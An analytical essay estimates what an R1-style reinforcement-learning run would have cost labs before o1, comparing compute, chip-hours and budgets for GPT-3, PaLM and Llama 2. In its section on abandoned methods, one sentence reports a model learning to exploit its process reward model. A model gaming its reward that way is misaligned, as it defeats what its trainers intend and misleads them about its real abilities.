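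The figures for GPT-4 are much less certain. Epoch AI estimates from the hardware and the length of the run that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and labels the estimate low-precision. The best-known price comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that when someone at an MIT event asked about speculation that training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, Altman replied that it had cost more. CTV News quotes a similar remark from 2023, in which Altman said "foundational model training" cost "much more" than $100 million but didn't name GPT-4.

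*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost only $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Its estimates from rental prices are about twice as high on average. Including experiments but not staff, GPT-4's hardware cost rises to $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. So Altman's figure is plausible if it covered the whole project.

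### The RL stage as a share of each budget

The table shows R1-Zero's RL compute divided by each of these budgets, using both the recalculated figure and the older figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is based on a guess at the batch size.

| Pretraining budget | FLOP | RL stage at 1.3 × 10²² | RL stage at 6 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 4% | 190% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.5% | 71% |
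| Llama 2, all four sizes (2023) | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.9% | 40% |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% | 24% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.06% | 3% |

Whether the RL stage would have fit a 2020 budget depends entirely on which column is right. By the recalculated figure, it would have added little to GPT-3's training compute. By the older one, OpenAI would have needed nearly twice GPT-3's compute on top of the original training run, for a method nobody had shown to work. The choice of column matters almost as much for several models from 2021 and 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP each for Google's LaMDA and for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, so the older figure would have roughly doubled their compute budgets.

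The choice matters much less for PaLM. An extra 24% is a serious expense, but a company that could afford PaLM could probably have afforded that too. The choice makes no practical difference for GPT-4.

The older figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the RL stage can't be right, because R1-Zero's chips couldn't have done that much computation in 101,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI gives the H800's 16-bit peak as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Running at that speed the whole time, the chips would have done 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Even at the faster 8-bit peak that Epoch AI assumed for DeepSeek's chips, the limit is about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

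A more cautious version of the recalculated figure uses the same method with the 5–20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for RL. At those rates, 101,000 hours would be 1.8 to 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 6% to 23% of GPT-3's compute. R1-Zero's utilisation was probably below that range, so readers who doubt the recalculated figure can still take a quarter of GPT-3's compute as an upper limit for the RL stage.

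OpenAI was already using similar amounts of compute on side projects. To see how ability changes with size, Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 alongside the main one. The 6.7-billion-parameter version took 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, almost exactly the recalculated figure for R1-Zero's RL stage. Cottier and colleagues estimate that all seven together took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, more than three times that figure.

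### The same comparison in chip time

Measuring the RL stage as a share of a training budget's FLOP understates its cost, because R1-Zero ran at only about 3.5% of its chips' peak, compared with 43% for Llama 2 70B. It is fairer to convert R1's chip hours into hours on the A100, the chip Meta used for Llama 2.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives 147,000 H800-hours for everything after the base model. There are two sensible exchange rates. One uses the chips' peak arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second:

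147,000 × 989 ÷ 312 ≈ 466,000 A100-hours

The other uses memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch weights and stored results. The H800 manages about 3.35 terabytes per second and the larger-memory version of the A100 about 2.0:

147,000 × 3.35 ÷ 2.0 ≈ 246,000 A100-hours

A range of 250,000 to 470,000 A100-hours seems fair for the RL stage. Arithmetic speed is the better guide for the learning part of RL, and memory bandwidth is the better guide for generating rollouts. Since generation probably took most of the time, the true figure is likely to be nearer the lower end. That end may be slightly too low, though, because DeepSeek relied on 8-bit floating point for V3 and the A100 has no such mode.

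OPT-175B and BLOOM are useful comparisons because they are about the size of GPT-3. OPT-175B was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Cottier and colleagues use its training logbook to put the length of the run at 793.5 hours. *LLaMA* (2023) assumes a cluster of 992 A100s, so the run would have taken about 787,000 A100-hours. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took 1.16 million A100-hours.

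| Pretraining run | A100-hours | R1's 250,000–470,000 hours as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 787,000 | 32–60% |
| BLOOM | 1,160,000 | 22–40% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,720,000 | 15–27% |
| Llama 2, all four sizes | 3,310,000 | 8–14% |

These shares are far above the 4% and 1.5% in the earlier table, partly because this table includes R1's second round, but R1-Zero alone would still come to between 21% and 41% of OPT-175B. A lab with a budget like GPT-3's would therefore have had to consider carefully whether to repeat R1's training, though it would have cost less than the pretraining the lab had just done.

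Meta could easily have paid for the RL stage in 2023. It used 1,038,336 A100-hours to train the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then held that model back from the release because it hadn't had time to test its safety properly. This was more than twice as many hours as R1 took, even when R1's hours are converted to A100-hours at the higher rate.

The comparison with PaLM and GPT-4 is rougher because they used other chips or undisclosed amounts of chip time. Cottier and colleagues rate the TPU v4 at 28% of the H100's speed, so R1's hours equal about 525,000 TPU-hours, or 6% of PaLM's. If GPT-4 trained on A100s at 40% utilisation, Epoch AI's FLOP estimate implies about 47 million A100-hours, and R1 would have needed 0.5% to 1% of that. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts GPT-4's training time at 90 to 100 days, so R1's computation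 would have taken half a day to a day on the same cluster.

The OPT-175B logbook also records a price of $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster, or about $2.52 per A100. At that rate, training R1 on A100s in 2022 would have cost between $630,000 and $1.2 million, two to four times DeepSeek's $294,000. This estimate does not cover RL on GPT-3 or PaLM.

### The RL that labs were already doing

By early 2022 OpenAI had run RL on nearly this scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. Training the 175-billion-parameter version with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for fine-tuning a model of the same size on human-written answers.

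60 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

In the same unit, R1-Zero's RL stage took about 150, only 2.5 times the 60 that InstructGPT's took. The ratio is rough, partly because some of the 60 went to training on ordinary pretraining text, which OpenAI mixed in because RLHF alone made the model worse at some standard tests.

InstructGPT's RL took 1.6% of GPT-3's compute. In March 2022, OpenAI reported that RLHF did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, and concluded that for its customers' tasks, this kind of training was a better use of money than larger models. It is hard to believe that OpenAI then passed over reasoning RL because it would have cost 2.5 times as much.

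The obvious difference is that the reward came from human raters instead of an answer key. Even with pretraining text mixed in, the model did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, a reading test that requires counting and simple arithmetic. This may have made RL look like a way to make models more polite but slightly worse at reasoning, though that is speculation. The paper also lists other methods that researchers might try, including expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly learns from improved versions of its own answers. But it suggests them for learning from the raters' data, so the aim was still to please people.

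Smaller groups were also doing RL and found it expensive. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a PPO run on 100,000 samples that took 730 A100-hours, or about $1,800 at OPT's rate. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million rollouts, 53 times as many. The 2023 paper attributes the cost to slow sample generation and to parts of the system having to wait for each other, much the same problems that DeepSeek had later. Its solution was to train on a fixed set of answers instead, which took 65 hours. This was sensible for a group short of chips, but a model trained that way does not learn from its own new attempts.

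### Laboratories and universities

Touvron and colleagues write that the need for computing had limited the development of large language models to "a few players". R1's training would have been a small expense for those few. Meta used 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop the first LLaMA models, and the same cluster could have done R1's training in five to ten days. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Not all of that went to training, but even the $1.2 million version of R1 would have cost less than 0.3% of it.

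These percentages leave out one cost that a rich lab did have. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times what they attribute to the final training run. Once a company owns a cluster like that, running an RL experiment mostly means giving up other work the chips could have done. That trade-off made reasoning research controversial inside OpenAI.

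Small research projects worked with budgets of a few thousand dollars. The experiments in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) ran on one GPU at a time, except for queries to GPT-3, which cost $2,826.73. *Skill over Scale* (2023) describes a model trained on four GPUs for about 30 days, at an estimated computing cost of $1,600. If these budgets are at all typical of university groups, training R1 at 2022 prices would have cost several hundred times what such a group could spend.

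Besides money, such groups lacked access to the weights of the largest models. Outside researchers could pay to query GPT-3, but without its weights they couldn't run their own RL on it at any price. In 2020 and 2021, only the companies that built the largest models could realistically have tried RL on them.

That changed in 2022 with BLOOM, whose weights are public. BigScience, a large research collaboration, trained it on 384 A100s with a grant of about €3 million. R1's RL stage, at 250,000 to 470,000 A100-hours, would have occupied that cluster for four to seven weeks. Few universities could have bought such a cluster, which would have cost around $12 million with servers and networking at 2020 prices, by Cottier and colleagues' method. But a collaboration with access to a public supercomputer could have had enough compute for an R1-sized RL stage about two years before o1.

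A single university group could also have afforded a much smaller RL run. The cheapest fresh runs on Qwen2.5 models cost between $5 and about $1,000, well within the budgets above even if older chips had made them several times more expensive. But the group wouldn't have had Qwen2.5, and the open models of 2022 were only about as good as GPT-3.

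## What an R1-style run would have cost on the models and chips of the time

The percentages so far compare the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 with budgets for other models. A lab in 2021 didn't have V3, so it would have had to run the RL stage on its own model and chips, both of which would have made the same training more expensive.

The estimates below are for the cost of running R1-Zero's training schedule on GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2 70B, whether or not the training would have worked. They are rough because they are calculated from published settings.

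### The same rollouts on older models

R1-Zero's 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million rollouts. At the assumed average of 8,000 tokens, that makes 42.6 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues count 8 FLOP per parameter for each of them, so for GPT-3:

42.6 billion × 175 billion × 8 ≈ 6.0 × 10²² FLOP

| | Parameters used per token | RL stage, FLOP | Pretraining, FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
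| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²³ | 3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 6.0 × 10²² | 3.14 × 10²³ | 19% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 7% |

Running a reference model, as DeepSeek did, would add a quarter to the three older models' figures and bring GPT-3's share to 24%.

GPT-3 needs almost five times as many FLOP as V3 to process the same text, although V3 is nearly four times as large. This is because GPT-3 is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, while V3 keeps most of its parameters in small sub-networks called experts. According to Epoch AI, each layer with experts sends a token to only 8 of 256, plus one more that every token uses.

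*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists two sparse models that Google trained in 2020, GShard with 619 billion parameters and Switch Transformer with 1.5 trillion. Both used well under 1% of their parameters for each token. A lab that started RL from a model like these would have paid far less per rollout, but GShard was a translation system, and the best-known general models of the period were dense.

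Model size explains the FLOP in the table, but it doesn't explain the shares. The number of parameters appears in both the RL count and the pretraining count, so it cancels:

share = (8 × rollout tokens) ÷ (6 × pretraining tokens)

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens and V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 49 times as many. The same rollouts therefore take up about 49 times as large a share of GPT-3's pretraining budget as of V3's. By later standards, OpenAI pretrained GPT-3 on very few tokens for its size.

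### Chip-hours at R1-Zero's efficiency

R1-Zero's training ran at about 3.5% of its chips' 16-bit peak. If GPT-3 had run equally badly on the V100, the Nvidia chip OpenAI used for it, with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second:

6.0 × 10²² ÷ (125 trillion × 0.035 × 3,600) ≈ 3.8 million V100-hours

Patterson and colleagues report that GPT-3's pretraining took 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million GPU-hours. The RL stage would have taken about 16 days on the same cluster, slightly longer than pretraining.

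| | Chip and its peak, trillion FLOP per second | RL stage, chip-hours | Pretraining, chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | V100, 125 | 3.8 million | 3.55 million | 107% |
| PaLM | TPU v4, 275 | 5.3 million | 8.4 million | 63% |
| Llama 2 70B | A100, 312 | 610,000 | 1.72 million | 35% |

These shares are much higher than the FLOP shares because pretraining used the chips much more efficiently than an R1-style run would have. GPT-3's pretraining ran at 20% of the chips' peak throughput, PaLM's at about 30% including downtime, and Llama 2 70B's at 43%.

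The pretraining estimate is fairly reliable. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, assumes a slightly faster V100 and estimates 311 hours for GPT-3 instead of 355. Using that figure would raise the RL share to about 122%.

At the 2022 price of $2.52 per A100-hour, the RL run on Llama 2 would have cost about $1.5 million, over seven times what DeepSeek paid for R1-Zero. Lambda estimated GPT-3's pretraining cost at more than $4.6 million, so RL on GPT-3 would have cost roughly another $5 million.

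The chip-hours don't depend on the guess about rollout length. If R1-Zero's rollouts were shorter than 8,000 tokens, the older models would have had less to write, but R1-Zero's own utilisation must also have been lower, and the two changes cancel. What remains is DeepSeek's reported 101,000 GPU-hours, adjusted for the model and the chip:

chip-hours = 101,000 × (active parameters ÷ 37 billion) × (989 trillion ÷ peak of the older chip)

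The shares depend on which peak is used for DeepSeek's chips. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit peak of 1,500 trillion, but the older chips had no equivalent for this kind of work. Using that peak instead of 989 trillion raises the shares to 161% for GPT-3, 96% for PaLM and 53% for Llama 2 70B.

### Would the older models have run as inefficiently?

All of these chip-hour figures are based on the assumption that a dense model on older chips would have reached the same fraction of peak throughput as V3 did. For PaLM, this can be checked against measurements.

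Pope and colleagues ran PaLM on 64 TPU v4s in 2022. When it wrote 512 answers at once, it produced 64 tokens of each in 6.0 seconds, a utilisation of 33%:

512 × 64 ÷ (6.0 × 64 chips) ≈ 85 tokens per second per chip

At that speed, generating all 42.6 billion tokens would have taken about 140,000 TPU-hours. Training on them at the efficiency of PaLM's pretraining would have taken another 460,000, for a total of 600,000 TPU-hours, or 7% of what pretraining took instead of 63%.

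That is a best case, because all 512 answers in the test kept going together. In RL, most answers finish early and leave chips idle until the rest are done, which is closer to running a smaller batch. With 64 answers at a time, utilisation fell to 14%, but each answer grew by about 35 tokens per second, compared with the 50 at which DeepSeek served R1 to its customers. Google could therefore have finished the longest rollouts almost as quickly as DeepSeek in 2022, with a dense model of 540 billion parameters. Even at 14% utilisation, the whole RL stage would have come to only about 9% of pretraining.

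PaLM was unusually well suited to generating many long answers at once because its attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens, share a single cache of earlier results. This design is called multiquery attention. In the standard design, each head keeps its own cache. Pope and colleagues calculated that with 512 answers on 64 chips, PaLM had room for 10,700 tokens in each answer, compared with 330 for a version with standard attention.

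The idea came from *Fast Transformer Decoding*, which had already measured the underlying problem in 2019. A small translation model with standard attention took 46 microseconds to generate a token and 13.2 microseconds to train on one. Generating a token needs at most a third of the arithmetic of training on one, so generation used the chip about a tenth as efficiently as training did.

GPT-3 had the standard design, with 96 layers that each store two lists of 12,288 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number:

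96 × 12,288 × 2 × 2 ≈ 4.7 megabytes per token

An 8,000-token answer from GPT-3 would need 38 gigabytes of cache, more than even the larger, 32-gigabyte V100 can hold. If 32 of these chips shared one copy of the model, the weights would take up 350 of their 1,024 gigabytes, leaving room for 17 complete answers of 8,000 tokens at once, or 71 of 2,000.

For every new token, the chips must read nearly all of that memory, which takes at least 36 milliseconds at the V100's 0.9 terabytes per second. Generation would run at about 4% of peak with the long answers and 17% with the short ones. If learning ran as efficiently as GPT-3's pretraining, the whole RL stage would reach about 10% of peak with long answers and 19% with short ones. Waiting for stragglers would lower both figures, so the 3.5% may be roughly right for GPT-3.

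Llama 2 70B is closer to PaLM in this respect, since groups of its attention heads share caches. It also avoids the heavy arithmetic of V3's attention. According to Epoch AI, V3's attention requires as much arithmetic as its parameters once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens. For Llama 3 70B, which has nearly the same design as Llama 2 70B, that happens at around 50,000 tokens.

Dense models also generally make better use of their chips. When V3 writes many answers at once, different tokens need different experts, so the chips have to fetch most of the 671 billion parameters even though each token uses only 37 billion. The experts are also on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between them. Epoch AI calculates that sending tokens to their experts during pretraining could have taken 11 days of the 55-day run if all the traffic had used the slower network. DeepSeek worked hard to hide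 these delays and still reached only 23% of its chips' 8-bit peak. V3's advantage is therefore smaller in chip time than in FLOP. The estimates above assume the same low utilisation for dense models, so they are probably too high for PaLM and Llama 2.

### The software of the time

Better software could be another reason RL became practical later. DeepSeek generated its rollouts with vLLM, an open-source program released in 2023, too late for a lab in 2021 to use. vLLM allocates cache memory to each answer in small blocks as the answer grows, so more answers fit on a chip.

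But the earlier programs could still make reasonable use of the chips. Pope and colleagues compare their results with published tests of FasterTransformer, Nvidia's software for running large models. On a 530-billion-parameter model, FasterTransformer reached up to 46% utilisation with 16 A100s and 33% with 32. These figures are upper limits for RL, because the tests had short answers and included reading the prompt, which is much more efficient than writing the answer.

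Newer software doesn't guarantee high utilisation either. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek also kept extra copies of the busiest experts to spread the load, and the run still averaged 3.5% utilisation. The comparison with PaLM isn't a fair test of the software, because DeepSeek's figure covers a whole RL run and PaLM's comes from a benchmark. But it suggests that RL scheduling can reduce utilisation more than the older software did.

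Combining training and generation was also difficult. When Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 by RL in 2023, it spread the model's weights across many chips, which suits training. Generation then ran about 20 times slower, because the chips had to keep collecting the weights from one another. Meta largely solved this by gathering a full copy of the weights on each machine before generation began. A lab that missed the cause of the slowdown could have concluded that RL on a large model was unaffordable.

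Meta's run also suggests roughly how long the work would have taken. Each iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model used 512 answers, as many as one R1-Zero step, and took about 330 seconds. Meta stopped after 200 to 400 iterations. At that pace, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would have taken about 40 days if the answers were of ordinary chat length. Forty days on 640 A100s would match the 610,000 chip-hours estimated above, but the number of chips Meta used isn't public.

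The evidence is too mixed to pick a single utilisation, but 3.5% (R1-Zero's figure) to 20% (the top of the range Epoch AI assumes for RL) covers most of the plausible cases.

### Shorter answers

GPT-3 and PaLM could handle only 2,048 tokens, including the problem, and Llama 2 could handle 4,096, so none of them could have written 8,000 tokens. A lab would have had to extend these limits with extra training or accept much shorter reasoning.

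With rollouts of 2,000 tokens, the RL stage needs a quarter of the FLOP, or 1.5 × 10²² for GPT-3, 4.6 × 10²² for PaLM and 0.6 × 10²² for Llama 2 70B. At a given utilisation, the chip-hours also fall to a quarter. The table shows the RL stage as a share of each model's pretraining chip-hours.

| | Rollout length | At 3.5% utilisation | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8,000 tokens | 107% | 37% | 19% |
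| | 2,000 tokens | 27% | 9% | 5% |
| PaLM | 8,000 tokens | 63% | 22% | 11% |
| | 2,000 tokens | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,000 tokens | 35% | 12% | 6% |
| | 2,000 tokens | 9% | 3% | 2% |

Shortening the rollouts saves less if R1-Zero's were already short, and their length is unknown. If R1-Zero's rollouts averaged 5,000 tokens, its utilisation was 2.2%, and the shares for 2,000-token rollouts at that efficiency are 43% for GPT-3, 25% for PaLM and 14% for Llama 2 70B.

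On the other hand, 2,000 tokens is too high an average for GPT-3 and PaLM. The maths problems in DeepSeek's training set average 122 tokens, which would have left about 1,900 for an answer, and most answers would have been much shorter. R1-Zero's answers probably averaged no more than a quarter of their length limit for most of the run. If GPT-3's rollouts had averaged 500 tokens, an RL stage at 3.5% utilisation would have taken about 7% as many chip-hours as pretraining and cost about $300,000.

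A limit of 2,000 tokens would also have shortened the wait for the longest answers and let each chip process more answers at once. This would probably have raised utilisation, so the left-hand column is pessimistic for short rollouts.

### Cheaper and more expensive versions

The largest estimates assume that a lab would have needed all 5.3 million rollouts. A weaker model might have needed more, because more of its groups would have contained no right answer. A model with a 1% success rate would have needed about six times as many groups as V3 does on AIME problems. Unless the lab chose easier problems, RL on GPT-3 could then have cost more than pretraining did, even with fairly short answers.

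A lab that only wanted to know whether the method worked could also have stopped much sooner. DeepSeek sorted R1-Zero's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, by difficulty. On the three easiest of the five levels, accuracy quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. The later steps mainly improved accuracy on the harder problems. The model also corrected itself more visibly as training went on. It hardly ever wrote "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more after step 8,000. Stopping after a tenth of the steps would have cut the cost by more than 90%, since the early answers were also the shortest, though the lab might have missed this self-correction, the most striking behaviour.

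Using smaller models would also have greatly reduced the compute needed. R1-Zero's full schedule on the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, with 8,000-token rollouts and 3.5% utilisation, would have taken about 610,000 TPU-hours, or 7% of what Google used to pretrain the largest PaLM. On OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, with 2,000-token rollouts, the full schedule would have taken about 70,000 V100-hours, or 2% of what pretraining the largest GPT-3 took.

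The cheapest plausible first experiment would have combined a small model with a short run. PocketRL, the $5 run on a Qwen model, used 500 updates of 128 rollouts, or 64,000 in total. The same number on the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, at 2,000 tokens each, comes to:

64,000 × 2,000 × 6.7 billion × 8 ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Even at 3.5% utilisation, that is about 440 V100-hours, or less than $1,000 at the price implied by Lambda's estimate. On the full GPT-3, it would have taken about 11,000 V100-hours and around $15,000, or 0.3% of the pretraining cost.

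## Costs that the final run leaves out

The prices so far are all for runs that worked. A lab that set out to invent reasoning training in 2021 would also have paid for its failures, and if it had succeeded, its model would have needed far more computing per answer than GPT-3.

### What DeepSeek tried first

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes more of the work that the paper's $294,000 cost table omits. DeepSeek first tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. It then moved to a 32-billion-parameter dense model, a 230-billion-parameter mixture of experts and finally V3, and these larger models improved a lot. Promising results on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, perhaps the same as the 32-billion one, gave DeepSeek the confidence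 to train R1-Zero.

It is possible to put a rough price on one of these runs. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter model for over 10,000 steps, with the same 512 rollouts per step as R1-Zero. If the rollouts were about as long and the chips as poorly used, scaling R1-Zero's hours gives:

101,000 × (32 ÷ 37) × (10,000 ÷ 10,400) ≈ 84,000 H800-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to $168,000, more than half of R1's total published cost. The true figure may be lower, because dense models tend to run more efficiently on their chips. DeepSeek presents the run as a comparison with fine-tuning on R1's answers, so it may have come after R1.

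DeepSeek abandoned two other methods. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge automatically whether a step was right. Retraining the reward model whenever the main model learned to exploit it would also take extra computing.

The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepSeek borrowed from the Go program AlphaGo. The model split its solution into parts, and a value model guided the search towards promising ones. But text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand from each point, which could leave the model stuck on a mediocre solution. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value model good enough to guide the search.

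A lab in 2021 might well have tried tree search first, because it had already worked for Go and rewarding only the final answer looks crude by comparison. DeepSeek doesn't report GPU-hours for any of these attempts, so outsiders can't tell whether they cost half as much as R1 or twenty times as much.

### Measured ratios of search to success

Some other projects have published figures for both the whole project and the best run. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their study, just over 4 times the 100,000 GPU-hours used for that run. Wang and colleagues spent $798 on all their Tina experiments, about 89 times the $9 they spent on the best version.

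Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as its best run. Khatri and colleagues made theirs very long to test a forecast. Before that, they compared individual settings in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones, and tested the combination without each component in turn, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. One such run for each of eight components would take 128,000 GPU-hours, more than the long run. If they had skipped the long run and released a model trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, their ratio would have been about 19.

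Tina's $9 covers only the best saved version, while the $798 total includes $288 of testing and many comparisons of datasets and settings. The total is only about 8 times the cost of the most expensive single experiment, which was $94.

Neither ratio measures what a first discovery would have required. Khatri and colleagues combined methods that other people had invented. Wang and colleagues took their data and recipes from open projects, started from a model that had learned to reason from R1, and barely had to search for settings. A lab working before o1 would have had none of this help. When a run failed, it wouldn't have known whether a setting or the idea itself was wrong, so its ratio could have been much higher. But it wouldn't have needed a 16,000-hour run to find out how much each component contributed.

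*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports something closer to the compute needed for a first discovery. It describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by RL. Over ten months of training, OpenAI made more than twenty major changes to the network, settings and game environment, keeping the learned weights each time. The training took 770 petaflop/s-days, and the system beat the world champions. OpenAI then trained a new version from scratch with the final set-up. The new version took 150 petaflop/s-days to train and won over 98% of its games against the original.

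The first success therefore took about five times as much computing as the repeat, not counting any separate experiments. If OpenAI had started again after each of twenty changes, at 150 petaflop/s-days each time, it would have needed twenty times as much computing as the repeat.

R1-Zero's RL stage took about 150 petaflop/s-days by the recalculated figure, the same as the repeat run. A year before GPT-3, OpenAI had already used about five times that much computation on RL for a game.

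The ratios are lower for pretraining. Cottier and colleagues estimate, mainly from GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run. *BLOOM* (2022) attributes about 37% of the project's carbon emissions to the final training, which implies a ratio of 2.7 if emissions are proportional to computing. These projects scaled up a method already known to work, so the ratio for inventing reasoning RL was probably higher.

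Staff could have cost more than the chips. Cottier and colleagues use a median of $330,000 a year for a researcher's pay, including equity and overheads. At that rate, ten people working for a year would cost $3.3 million, eleven times R1's published cost.

### How OpenAI divided its computing

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what whole companies spent on final runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. The spending outside final runs went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

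| | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |

The OpenAI row is the least certain. Epoch AI based the $5 billion on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The total looks plausible because OpenAI's audited accounts put all research and development that year at $7.81 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The cost of the final runs is less certain than the total. Epoch AI's ranges for the size, length and hourly price of GPT-4.5's training give a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion for that model alone.

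The ratio of 10 also covers video generation and everything else OpenAI was working on, so it isn't a ratio for reasoning alone. Epoch AI simply assumed that training the o-series took 1% to 30% as much computing as its base models. One percent of the $4.5 billion that didn't go to final runs would be $45 million, about 150 times R1's bill. OpenAI could have spent that much on reasoning experiments in 2024, and these figures wouldn't show it. But Brown was already convinced by the end of 2023, when OpenAI had less computing, so much of the search must have been done on a smaller budget.

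Denain and Wu also consider whether companies that came later spent a larger share on final runs, as would be expected if finding the recipe was the expensive part. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

### R1's bill times 4, 10 and 100

A ratio of four is roughly Khatri and colleagues', ten is OpenAI's in 2024, and a hundred is a little higher than Tina's. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that OpenAI projected in internal documents that it would spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022. The table shows each total as a share of that budget, including the earlier estimates for R1's training on A100s at 2022 prices and for R1-Zero's full schedule on GPT-3.

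| Cost of one success | × 4 | × 10 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's published bill, $294,000 | $1.2 million (0.3%) | $2.9 million (0.7%) | $29 million (7%) |
| R1 on A100s, $630,000 to $1.2 million | $2.5–4.8 million (about 1%) | $6–12 million (2–3%) | $63–120 million (15–29%) |
| R1-Zero's schedule on GPT-3, about $5 million | $20 million (5%) | $50 million (12%) | $500 million (120%) |

OpenAI could easily have paid 4 or 10 times R1's bill. Paying 100 times the bill, about six times the estimated price of GPT-3's pretraining, would have been a strain, but the company could have afforded it if its leaders believed in the project. With 2022 chips and prices, work on that scale would have used a large part of OpenAI's computing for the year. BigScience would have reached its limit at about ten times R1's bill, which is roughly the size of its whole grant for training BLOOM.

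A hundred full-length runs on GPT-3 would have cost too much, but a sensible lab would have done most of its search with shorter runs and smaller models.

A search also takes time. R1-Zero's training took 198 hours, so a hundred such runs in sequence would take 27 months. A lab can run experiments in parallel, but not when each depends on the result of the last. Brown took a similar time, roughly two years, to go from expecting a long wait to being convinced. That may be a coincidence, but a slow search could explain much of the delay even if the lab could afford every step.

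### The cost of every answer

A training bill also omits the cost of computing each answer, which recurs with every use. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, but that their headline results needed something like 30 times as much computing per answer.

Ord bases the figure of 30 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor. When both models wrote answers of the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better, and most of its advantage came from its ability to use much longer reasoning. Epoch AI had concluded from its own analysis of the same models that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, but on either account the extra cost of use was large.

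A thirtyfold increase in the cost of each interaction would have been a serious problem for a mass-market product in 2022. Kahn quotes Altman as saying that ChatGPT cost "single-digit cents" per interaction. Thirty times that is between 30 cents and $2.70. If a million people had each asked one question a day, the bill would have been $9 million to $81 million a month, and at the upper end OpenAI would have used up its 2022 computing budget in about five months.

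Demonstrating a research result takes far fewer answers. DeepSeek tests its models on AIME by generating 64 answers to each of 30 problems, or 1,920 in total. Even at $2.70 each, they would cost about $5,200. The RL stage also consists largely of generating long answers. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million of them for $202,000, or about 4 cents each, including the cost of training on them. A lab that could afford the training could therefore afford to test the model.

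Managers might still have refused to fund a model that was too expensive to sell. But OpenAI wasn't choosing its research by profit margin in 2022, when it projected revenue of just under $30 million and a loss of $544.5 million. Researchers were also already using extra computing to produce answers. DeepSeek's supplement cites a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues for the method of generating several solutions and having a separate model pick the best.

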